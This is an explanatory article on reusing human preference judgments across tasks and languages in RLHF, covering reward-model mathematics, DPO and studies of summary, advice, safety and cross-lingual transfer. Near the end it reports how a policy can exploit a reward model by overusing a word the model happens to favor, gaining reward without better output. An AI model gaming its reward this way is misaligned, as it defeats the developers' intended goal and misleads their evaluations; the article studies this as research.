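# When human preference judgments on one task can be reused for another

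## What preference data records and how it can be reused

Preference data consists of human judgments about which of two AI outputs is better. Developers use these judgments to train chatbots, summarizers, image generators and robots for qualities that people recognize easily but struggle to write down as rules, such as the tact of a letter or the readability of a summary. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through ChatGPT and remains one stage in the training of large language models.

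Lambert (2025) estimates in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good preference data costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Many new teams therefore use an existing model trained on the judgments of other people, who judged different prompts, perhaps for a different purpose. The source task is the one on which people gave the judgments, and the target task is the one on which a developer wants to use them. Whether the judgments can be reused on the target task depends first on what they recorded.

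### How a preference pair comes about

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person judged better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia built one of the largest public collections of these pairs, with 40,476 items. The researchers took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and had two of 17 language models answer each one. Three to five people then independently compared the two answers. Each person chose one of six grades, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and explained the choice in a sentence or two. The researchers removed an item if any annotator judged both answers invalid. Otherwise, they took the three grades that agreed most and averaged them, but dropped the item if even those three were far apart. They also left pairs out of training if the average rounded to zero.

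Much of the disagreement among raters is therefore lost before training starts, and often the strength of their judgments is lost too. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an eight-point scale in its early work and then, as Lambert notes, reduced each rating to a winner and a loser.

The chosen response may still be bad, because the rater only compares it with the one alternative on the screen. A rater who sees two wrong answers to a sum still picks one. Some choices don't express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes real attitudes from preferences that raters form on the spot from whatever stands out, and from answers by people who have no preference but click because the task requires it. A rater's standard may also drift during a shift, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that annotation conditions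 systematically distort labels. These problems matter more for reuse than for ordinary training, because a judgment that depended on what caught the rater's eye in one pair of summaries gives little reason to expect the same judgment on a pair of emails.

### From pairs to a score

A reward model is a model that gives any response a score, after training on preference pairs. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with judgments they use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the score difference:

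$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the responses and $r$ is the score. If $A$ scores 1.2 and $B$ scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is about 0.69.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded judgments become probable. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response, the loss is

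$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is the ordinary logistic regression loss, applied to the difference between the two scores. In the example, it is 0.37 if the rater chose $A$ and 1.17 if the rater chose $B$. If the rater chose $B$, the next update is larger and raises $B$'s score relative to $A$'s.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability, 0.69, as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The constant added to both scores can vary from prompt to prompt, because the two responses being compared answer the same prompt. A score of 1.2 for a recipe and 1.2 for a computer program therefore do not mean equal quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether responses that it favors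 with 69% probability win about 69% of the time) and the behavior it produces downstream.

The formula also rests on assumptions that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as often violated. Preferences must be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. One number must capture everything that matters about a response. It must make no difference who did the rating. These may be tolerable approximations within a single task with one set of instructions. They become harder to defend when the pairs come from two tasks, because the one number then has to serve two standards and two groups of raters.

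A reward model returns a number for any text, including text unlike anything in its training pairs. This makes reuse easy to try, but it also means that no error appears when reuse fails.

### From a score to a policy

The policy is the model that produces the responses (or, in a robot, the actions). In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward responses with high scores. Because the score is only a stand-in for human judgment, developers subtract a penalty for moving far from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage. The quantity to maximize is

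$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, KL a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty.

Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

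Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The penalized objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

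The term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the implied score difference is about 0.14. The implied preference probability is then about 0.53, so training on this loss continues to increase the score difference.

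The choice between these methods affects what a developer can reuse on another task. Wu (2025) argues in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, that a trained reward model can serve several tasks, while methods without one tend to stay tied to their original task. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) provides some experimental support by comparing ordinary reward models with the score that a DPO policy implies. The two performed about equally on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where the ordinary reward model was more accurate in 52% of runs. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of runs, and the DPO score was less accurate by 3 points on average and 7 at most. The models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in today's much larger models. The limit applies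 to the trained policy, and the preference pairs can still be used with any method.

### What can differ between source and target

Four things can change when judgments move to a new task.

- The prompts can change. People compared answers to gardening questions, and the developer now wants a model that answers questions about tax returns.
- The responses can change while the prompts stay the same. The old gardening answers came from a model that rambled, so raters mostly chose between long and short. The new model writes tidily, and its answers differ in whether the advice would kill the plant.
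- The criterion, meaning the standard by which raters judge one response better, can change. Of two descriptions of the same dish, a restaurant owner picks the more appetizing one for the menu and the more complete one for the allergy sheet.
- The raters can change. Professional cooks and parents of small children taste the same two curries and disagree about which is better.

Lin and colleagues tested changes of prompt and changes of response separately. For prompts, they trained on judgments of summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same raters had judged. For responses, they kept a dataset's prompts and had a different model write new answers. Responses can change even when the task stays the same, because training alters the policy, which then writes responses that no rater has compared. This is why Lambert describes a working assumption in the field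 that the best pairs come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

The HelpSteer3 collection has examples of the other two changes, a change of criterion and a change of raters. Wang and colleagues told annotators to check for helpful comments and established coding style in programming tasks, and to penalize answers in the wrong language in multilingual tasks. Annotators from one vendor gave mostly firm verdicts, while those from a second vendor, who handled the multilingual part, hedged much more often. The researchers suspect that differences in the vendors' training explain this, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality.

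That ambiguity is typical. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, and acknowledge that prompts, responses, annotation procedures and preference policies may all have changed at once. A drop in accuracy in such a test shows that something failed to carry over, but not which of these changes was responsible.

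The distinction matters because the remedies differ. New prompts and responses may differ from those the reward model was trained on, so a shortcut such as length may stop working, but a single scoring rule could still be right on both tasks. A new criterion or new raters can reverse the label on the same pair. If source raters choose A and target raters choose B, no single scoring rule can match both, and more source data only makes the reward model favor A more strongly, which is wrong for the target task. The reward model can fit both tasks only if its input indicates which task it is scoring.

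### Three ways to reuse the data

A reward model trained on the source task can be applied to the target task unchanged. This is called zero-shot transfer when no target judgments are used. It is the cheapest way to reuse preference data because it requires no new annotation, but it leaves the developer with no target pairs for checking the result.

Joint training fits one model to pooled source and target pairs. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained models on two public preference collections, separately and together. One collection helped more with safety and with keeping answers on topic, while the other helped more with factual accuracy. Training on both gave the best average score for every base model they tried. However, an average over six kinds of task can hide a loss on the single task a developer is targeting.

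The remaining option is to train on the source first and then adapt the model with a few target labels. The order matters when the target set is small. With a hypothetical 50,000 source pairs and 500 target pairs, simple pooling gives the target about 1% of the training signal, and the model will follow the source standard wherever the two conflict. Training on the target pairs in a separate final stage lets them override the source standard, but with so few pairs the model may also learn chance patterns in them.

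### When reuse does harm

Negative transfer means a worse result on the target than the same training would give without the source judgments. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, state it as an inequality. Let $A$ be a training algorithm, $S$ the source data, $T$ the target data and $R_T$ the expected error on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

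$$R_T\big(A(S,T)\big) > R_T\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big)$$

Whether reusing source data helps depends on how well the model does without it. Suppose a reward model trained only on a few target labels orders 65% of held-out target pairs as the raters did, and the same training with the source data added gives 60%. This is negative transfer of 5 percentage points, even though 60% is better than the 50% expected by chance. If the target labels alone had given 55%, reaching 60% with the source data would be a success.

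A comparison of results with and without the source data has to use the same algorithm in both cases, because otherwise the difference may come from a better method. The effect of the source data also depends on the number of target labels, as the 2018 paper explains. Almost any related source will help when there are no target labels, since the alternative is close to guessing, but even a slightly different source can hurt when there are enough labels to train a strong baseline. Any claim that a dataset is harmful for a task therefore has to give the number of target labels. Preference data can hurt even with no target labels, because a reused reward model can fall below 50% accuracy if the target criterion reverses the source criterion.

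Le and colleagues use the term "negative transfer" differently. They train a small teacher model on human judgments from the source and have it label pairs for a larger student. Transfer is negative, in their sense, when the student does worse on the target than its teacher, as it did in one case by 0.39 points. Since both models learned from source data, this comparison cannot show whether the source data did any harm.

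### Why the measures disagree

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs that a reward model orders as the raters did. Win rate is how often a judge, now usually another language model, prefers a trained policy's output to a reference output. The generalization gap is a model's source score minus its target score. These three measures often do not change together.

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. For example, a reward model might give nonsense a score of −1 and the policy's three usual drafts 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect and best-of-n picks the best draft, but reinforcement learning makes little progress because the usual drafts earn almost the same reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model like this can train a policy far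 more slowly than an inaccurate one with better-spread scores. The proof covers a simplified kind of policy, but the paper's experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with it. The paper also shows that a reward model's scores can be well spread for one policy and bunched for another, so a reward model that trained one policy well may train another slowly.

Malik and colleagues found the same difference between uses. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses, their benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. When 17 reward models were used for reinforcement learning, accuracy helped identify the worst ones but was otherwise little guide to results. Even when the reward model was accurate, results fell sharply if it and the policy came from different base models, or if it had been trained on different prompts than those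 in the reinforcement learning run.

Win rates depend on the judge and on the reference answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, checked their judge, a small OpenAI model, against people on a question-answering task. It agreed with them 62 to 80% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other. This supports using the judge, but gives less reason to trust small differences in win rate. The reference answers also affected the results. Before any fine-tuning, the language model Llama 3.1 8B beat them 54.59% of the time on the source questions and 61.37% on the target questions. This gap of −6.78 points (source minus target) existed before any preference data was used, because the target reference answers were easier to beat.

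A model with a small gap can also perform poorly on the target. Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model to imitate summaries. One version was trained on source and target examples together and had a gap of 4.25 and a target win rate of 57.31%. Another was trained on target summaries written by a larger model and had a gap of 12.33 and a target win rate of 83.37%. The second is the better choice for a developer who needs good summaries on the target, even though its gap is nearly three times as large.

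Detecting negative transfer requires another training run on the same target labels without the source pairs, because neither the gap nor a target score alone can show it.

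## From Reddit summaries to news, and from engineering questions to cooking

Preference judgments seem easiest to reuse when only the subject changes, because the system still writes summaries or gives advice and the raters' standard may hardly change. In an early test at OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on judgments of summaries of Reddit posts and then had it summarize news articles.

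### The 2020 experiment

The source data consisted of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site where people often end long posts with a short "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to imitate the posters' own summaries, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to improve the language model. The target task was summarizing articles from CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset that uses the two sites' bullet-point highlights as reference summaries. These articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The models' pretraining data included news, but the human judgments and reinforcement learning involved only Reddit posts.

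The rest of the setup changed little. The project's own labelers rated the news summaries under nearly the same instructions, but the researchers asked them to care less about flowing sentences, since the highlights were bullet points, and less about whether a summary served the author's purpose.

The policy's news summaries were much shorter than those of models trained on news, which made direct comparison awkward, so labelers scored each summary from 1 to 7. These are the results for models with 6.7 billion parameters:

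| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with example summaries in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Model trained to imitate Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| The same, then trained on judgments of Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| Model trained to imitate news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

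Imitating Reddit summaries did not raise the rating on news at this size, though with 1.3 billion parameters it raised it slightly, by 0.15 points. Training on the judgments raised the rating by 0.84, and imitating news summaries instead of Reddit ones raised it by 0.99. The judgments, mostly of summaries of posts about relationship problems, thus gave about 85% of the improvement that a training set of news summaries gave. The policy trained on them was given at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article, while the news-trained model was given up to 1,999. This handicap may have been small, because news stories put the main facts first.

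### How much of the gain was length

Longer summaries cover more, and labelers preferred summaries that covered more. To correct for length in the Reddit comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each judgment from the models that wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting this logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference between summaries of equal length. OpenAI reports that, with this correction, the preference rate for the 6.7B policy's summaries over the posters' own fell from 70% to 65%.

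Correcting for length was harder on news, because the lengths of the policy's summaries and the reference summaries barely overlapped. The researchers used a linear regression of rating on length, in which an extra 100 characters was associated with 0.87 more points for the policy's summaries and 0.14 more for the references. OpenAI concludes that the policy's summaries rate higher than the references at equal length, but the result depends on which summaries are adjusted. Adjusting the policy's summaries from their average of 175 characters to the references' average of 314 raises their rating from 5.25 to 6.46, far above the references' 5.54. Adjusting the references down to 175 characters lowers their rating to 5.35, still slightly above the policy's 5.25. The first adjustment is a large extrapolation, because 314 characters is more than four standard deviations above the policy's average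 length, so rough equality seems the safer reading.

The gain over the Reddit-imitating model is easier to defend. The policy's summaries were 48 characters longer than that model's. Scores rose with length by 0.38 points per 100 characters for one of the two models and 0.87 for the other, so the extra length accounts for between 0.18 and 0.42 points of the 0.84-point gain, leaving at least half of it.

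Matching the references was a modest achievement, however, because labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the references. The researchers read a sample of 143 comparisons to find out why. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated the opening sentences at least 3 points higher. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point, often because the highlights are written for readers who have seen the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

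The reward model's advantage over always picking the longer summary shrank from 12.8 percentage points on Reddit summaries to 4.1 on news. On pairs of news summaries, it matched a labeler's choice 66.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the length rule. On comparable Reddit pairs, the figures were 69.7% and 56.9%. Labelers matched each other 66.9% of the time on news, but because the length rule also came close to that rate, the reward model's similar score is not enough to show almost perfect transfer.

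The reward model probably did not carry over mainly a preference for length. Single labelers' judgments are noisy, but the researchers also had a small set of news pairs, each judged by at least three labelers. The reward model matched the pooled judgments 80.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the length rule, with standard errors of 6 and 8 points. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the reward model had learned something about good summaries that its accuracy against single labelers largely hid.

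### Three changes of subject in one study

In January 2026 Karouzos and colleagues repeated the move from Reddit to news with newer models and added two more changes of subject:

- For summaries, the source was about 92,000 preference pairs from the OpenAI data, and the target was CNN/DailyMail.
- For advice, the source was the Reddit forum AskEngineers and the target was AskCulinary, a forum for cooks. Both come from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes: an answer counts as better than another if it has the higher score despite having been posted later. The raters therefore changed along with the prompts, since each forum has its own voters.
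- For safety, the source was requests for help with cybercrime and the target was requests involving violence or physical harm. The pairs come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which annotators marked the safer of two responses.

The researchers tested each change in only one direction, in English, with two small models: Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, whose developers also publish its training data. They compared five preference objectives, which differ in where the responses come from during training.

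DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline objectives, meaning that they train on a fixed set of responses. KTO splits each pair and labels every response on its own as desirable or undesirable. ORPO combines preference training with imitation. Its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_c \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_r \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{1-\pi(y \mid x)}$$

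The first term makes the policy imitate the chosen response, and the second makes that response more likely relative to the rejected one.

PPO and GRPO are online objectives, that is, forms of reinforcement learning with a reward model, in which the policy keeps writing new responses. PPO trains a further model to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can tell whether a response did better than expected. GRPO avoids this by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and comparing each reward $r_i$ with the others:

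$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

Responses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the rest less likely.

OpenAI's GPT-5-nano judged whether the policy's summaries were better than the dataset's own, and whether its advice was better than the forum answer with more votes. The researchers checked its judgments against people's for advice but not for summaries. Their news win rates also use as the reference the highlights that Stiennon and colleagues found so weak.

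### A wide gap and a large gain on news

The main results for summaries are win rates in percent:

| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 41.78 | 39.14 |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit summaries | 59.57 | 36.07 | 43.09 | 39.04 |
| The same, then DPO on Reddit judgments | 89.87 | 58.09 | 40.74 | 41.70 |
| The same, but GRPO instead of DPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 51.10 | 42.80 |
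| The same, but PPO instead of DPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | 48.21 | 41.70 |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit and news summaries | 61.56 | 57.31 | 41.50 | 40.40 |
| The same, then DPO on Reddit judgments | 87.72 | 68.50 | 87.78 | 66.90 |

Llama had a generalization gap of 29.01 points before any fine-tuning or DPO, because it rarely beat the news references. Fine-tuning and DPO on Reddit data widened the gap by less than 3 points, to 31.78, and more than tripled the win rate on news. DPO on the Reddit judgments raised that win rate by 22 points over fine-tuning alone. Karouzos and colleagues emphasize the final gap and read it as a sign that offline training specializes too much in the source, but most of the gap existed before the training.

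GRPO's gap between Reddit and news was only 3.79 points. The researchers attribute this to how the methods train. DPO trains repeatedly on the same source pairs and reinforces whatever distinguishes the better response, including features that matter only on Reddit. In online training, the responses change as the policy changes, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. This explanation is plausible, but GRPO's news win rate was just 0.69 points above DPO's, and its gap is small because it did 27 points worse than DPO on Reddit. PPO did slightly better on news but ended up below its own starting point on Reddit, which the researchers attribute partly to forgetting and to PPO's known instability.

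These results therefore give a developer who needs news summaries little reason to prefer any of the three. When the fine-tuning stage included news examples, however, DPO was clearly better. With Llama, it reached 68.50% on news, while GRPO reached 60.74% and PPO 58.10% from the same starting point. The order was the same with OLMo, at 66.90% for DPO, 55.87% for GRPO and 42.92% for PPO.

Those news examples made the Reddit judgments much more useful on news. OLMo gained under 3 points on news from DPO when it had imitated only Reddit summaries, and 26.5 points when it had imitated both kinds. Llama gained 11.2 points in the mixed setting, from a higher start. Developers can often get such examples without hiring raters, because they are summaries rather than judgments about summaries. The examples probably help because a policy has to produce something that looks like a news summary before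 a preference for better summaries can improve it much. Consistent with this, DPO applied to Llama with no prior fine-tuning reached 85.17% on Reddit but only 38.29% on news.

Surprisingly, fine-tuning on the target last gave worse results. Llama reached 56.40% on news when it was trained to imitate news summaries first and Reddit summaries second, and 35.22% in the opposite order. Adding DPO on Reddit judgments after the better order raised the result to 65.56%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late training on news damaged the summarizing skill learned from Reddit. Another possible explanation is that a model that ends its training by imitating the reference highlights also learns to leave out what the headline said.

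### Pseudo-labels from a larger model

A developer without target judgments can also have another model supply them. Karouzos and colleagues gave each news article to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and sampled three summaries. They treated each summary as the chosen response and the original reference as the rejected one. No person or model compared the two before they became a training pair. In a check on 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the larger model's summary 96.5% of the time.

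Imitating these summaries gave Llama 3.1 8B the news win rate of 83.37% mentioned earlier, and OLMo 70.54%. Training on the pseudo-labeled pairs afterwards added almost nothing. With DPO, Llama fell to 78.50% and OLMo rose to 72.26%. The success therefore came mostly from imitating good summaries rather than from the pseudo-labels themselves, which mark one summary as better than another.

The larger model might have helped only because it writes well, regardless of topic. To test this, the researchers had it summarize Reddit posts instead and trained Llama on the result. With DPO, the news win rate was 62.88%, compared with 58.09% using the original human data from Reddit and 78.50% using pseudo-labels on news. They attribute the first difference, 4.79 points, to the larger model's quality and the second, 15.62 points, to the relevance of the news articles. The number of examples does not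 explain the result, because training on a tenth of the news pseudo-labels, which was fewer examples than the Reddit set contained, still gave 77.08%.

The Reddit scores from the same control complicate this account. Llama's Reddit win rate was 72.41% after imitating the larger model's Reddit summaries and 95.70% after imitating its news summaries. If relevance to the task were the main cause, the Reddit summaries should have helped more. Something about the news summaries helped on both tasks, and length is an obvious candidate. The win rates do not control for length, whereas the 2020 analysis tried to. In one published example, about video technology in football, the pseudo-labeled policy's summary has about 100 words and the reference about 40. The judge's instructions asked for a concise summary, so length may not fully explain the gains, but the experiment does not rule it out.

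The result also hints that transfer works better from news to Reddit than from Reddit to news. Imitating news summaries worked very well on Reddit posts, but imitating summaries of Reddit posts gave only 44.15% on news. This may be because long articles are harder to summarize than short posts.

Pseudo-labels also made the summaries less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured variety as one minus the average similarity of the summaries' meanings, as represented by a separate language model. Variety was 0.46 for the Llama model trained to imitate Reddit summaries, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit judgments, and 0.07 with pseudo-labels, whether or not DPO followed. Online training on pseudo-labels kept more variety, at 0.22 with PPO and 0.25 with GRPO.

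Low variety between summaries of one article is not obviously bad, since they should all report the same facts, and the pseudo-labeled policy's summaries also contradicted each other less. The loss of variety was more visible across articles. Summaries of pieces on food trends, a Greek island and football all began with "The article discusses" and then reported what "the author" argued or described. About 10% of the pseudo-labeled policy's summaries followed this pattern, almost exactly the larger model's rate, compared with about 0.2% of the human references. The judge sees one article at a time, so its win rates don't measure this repetition.

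Wu and Choudhury, in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a way to use target texts without inventing labels for them. To train the reward model, they combine the usual preference loss on the source judgments with a second loss that reduces the difference between the distributions of source and target texts. The reward model then has to rely on features that both tasks share. The approach assumes that preferences express the same concepts in both domains. If cooks and engineers want different things from an answer, making their texts look alike to the reward model cannot reveal the difference.

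### Engineering advice and cooking advice

Advice at first appears to be the task where transfer succeeded in the 2026 study. The gaps between engineering and cooking were mostly within 8 points in either direction, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that helpfulness depends little on the subject. They suggest that clarity and directness matter in both forums.

Preference training, however, barely changed Llama's scores. Llama won 60.74% of engineering comparisons after imitating engineering answers and 60.73% after DPO on engineering judgments. On cooking, it won 61.45% after DPO, compared with 61.37% for the untrained model. Since DPO produced no measurable gain on engineering, the gap between the two tasks would be small whether or not the judgments transferred to cooking.

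A more informative comparison starts from models that had already imitated cooking answers. The table gives their win rates on cooking, before and after training on the engineering judgments:

| | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on cooking answers only | 64.94 | 66.68 |
| Then DPO on engineering judgments | 64.69 | 58.15 |
| Then KTO | 58.29 | 54.66 |
| Then ORPO | 54.92 | 60.08 |
| Then PPO | 65.05 | 65.53 |
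| Then GRPO | 62.15 | 63.50 |

Nine of the ten scores fell, some by more than 10 points, which is negative transfer in the strict sense. The smallest differences could be chance, but the larger ones are hard to attribute to it. ORPO's first term probably explains its losses, because it trains the model to imitate engineering answers again just after the model has learned to write cooking answers.

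Still, differences between engineers' and cooks' preferences are probably not the main cause, because Llama's scores on engineering questions also fell, from 63.81% to between 54.40% and 63.23% depending on the objective. The vote-based judgments, or the way these objectives used them, seem to have made answers on both subjects worse, as judged by GPT-5-nano. Training the same models on judgments from the cooking forum would have distinguished the two explanations, but the study did not do this.

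The answers differed in a way the win rates did not show. When a user asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the policy trained only on engineering data explained that they keep the bird from sticking and soak up fat that might otherwise smoke or catch fire. A policy that had also imitated cooking answers wrote about stock and gravy. GPT-5-nano tended to judge the engineering style helpful, so the researchers revised its instructions to ask for a professional culinary manner and common kitchen terms. This lowered the win rate on cooking by 3.02 points for the model that had imitated engineering answers and by 3.83 points for the one that had also gone through DPO.

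Karouzos and colleagues take this drop as a measure of the wrong style. But the model trained to imitate real answers from the cooking forum lost 3.49 points under the same instructions, about as much as the engineering-trained models. Ordinary forum users do not necessarily write like professional chefs either. The pseudo-labeled policy gained 3.48 points after DPO, perhaps because the larger model's polished prose is closer to what the instructions describe. The turkey example convincingly illustrates style carrying over, but the domain-aware judge's scores do not show how common the problem is or how much it matters to cooks.

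### Refusing one kind of harm and another

For the safety pair, the score is the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe. Before training, Llama scored 38.40% on cybercrime requests and 32.90% on requests involving violence, and OLMo scored 35.94% and 48.22%. Fine-tuning on cybercrime responses left the score on violence at 39 to 42%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that refusals of cybercrime requests do not transfer to requests involving violence.

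The models may not have learned to refuse cybercrime in the first place. After GRPO on the cybercrime judgments, Llama scored 39.50% on violence and only 43.90% on cybercrime itself. When training did improve refusal of cybercrime, much of the improvement also appeared on violence. Applying KTO directly to the untrained OLMo brought it to 74.52% on cybercrime and 76.49% on violence. When OLMo had first imitated cybercrime responses, the scores after KTO were 65.74% and 61.56%.

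This preliminary fine-tuning did far more damage to Llama, whose score on violence after KTO was 70.50% without it and 35.50% with it. The labels may explain why, since when both responses help a criminal, the one labeled safer is still unsafe. A model that imitates that response learns to comply, whereas a preference objective at least also pushes the model away from the worse response. Fine-tuning helped in the move from Reddit to news, where the chosen summaries were usually worth copying, but it may not help where the chosen responses are not.

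Pseudo-labels appeared to solve the problem almost completely. The larger model was told to decline harmful requests and suggest safe alternatives, and imitating its responses brought OLMo to 95.64% on violence. Adding DPO on the same pseudo-labels lowered OLMo to 63.14%, although KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. The moderation tool only checks for unsafe content, so a model that refused every request would also get a nearly perfect score. These scores show that the small model learned the larger one's caution, but not whether it still answers harmless questions, such as one about kitchen knives.

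## Judgments in one language reused in another

Raters may apply the same standard to responses in different languages. A summary that omits an article's main point is bad in Turkish as well as in English. The language models behind most reward models were already trained on text in many languages, so a reward model trained on judgments in one language might be able to score responses in others. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reuse Your Rewards*, and several later studies build on their experiment.

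### Six languages for summaries, three for dialogue

The summary ratings came from Seahorse, a dataset in which people rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Raters marked each summary as good or bad instead of comparing two, so the reward model was an ordinary classifier. For dialogue, the researchers used preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian from OpenAssistant, a collection of chats rated by volunteers. They trained one reward model per language and applied each to policies in every language. Each policy had already learned to imitate examples in its own language, so only the judgments came from another language.

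The researchers used the reward models for best-of-n sampling, with 64 responses per prompt, and for reinforcement learning, which had little effect on dialogue. Judges compared the resulting outputs with those of the same policy before it used any judgments, so a win rate of 50% means no gain. The language models GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judged every combination of languages. Self-described native or advanced speakers judged outputs in English and Spanish.

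People preferred the improved output in all 22 cross-language combinations they judged, with win rates from 51.9% to 71.4%. Spanish judgments used for English dialogue had the highest win rate, 71.4%, compared with 67.6% for English judgments. English judgments barely improved Spanish dialogue, with a win rate of 52.0%. Each win rate is based on about 100 comparisons and has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points, so these human evaluations support the general finding better than they support any ranking of languages.

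The model judges saw far more examples. These are PaLM 2's win rates for best-of-n summaries, in percent:

| Language of the ratings | German summaries | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| English | 56.4 | 55.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
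| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 58.0 |

A few combinations fell below 50%, but the foreign reward model beat the native one in 17 of the 30 cross-language cases. For Russian summaries, all five foreign reward models did better than the one trained on Russian ratings.

### Why a foreign reward model can beat a native one

Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy is less able to exploit a reward model trained on another language. For example, if highly rated German summaries happen to contain a certain word more often than the rest, the reward model learns to give that word a high score. A German policy can then gain reward by using the word more, without writing better summaries. A Turkish policy almost never writes the word, so the reward model's preference for it does no harm when training that policy.

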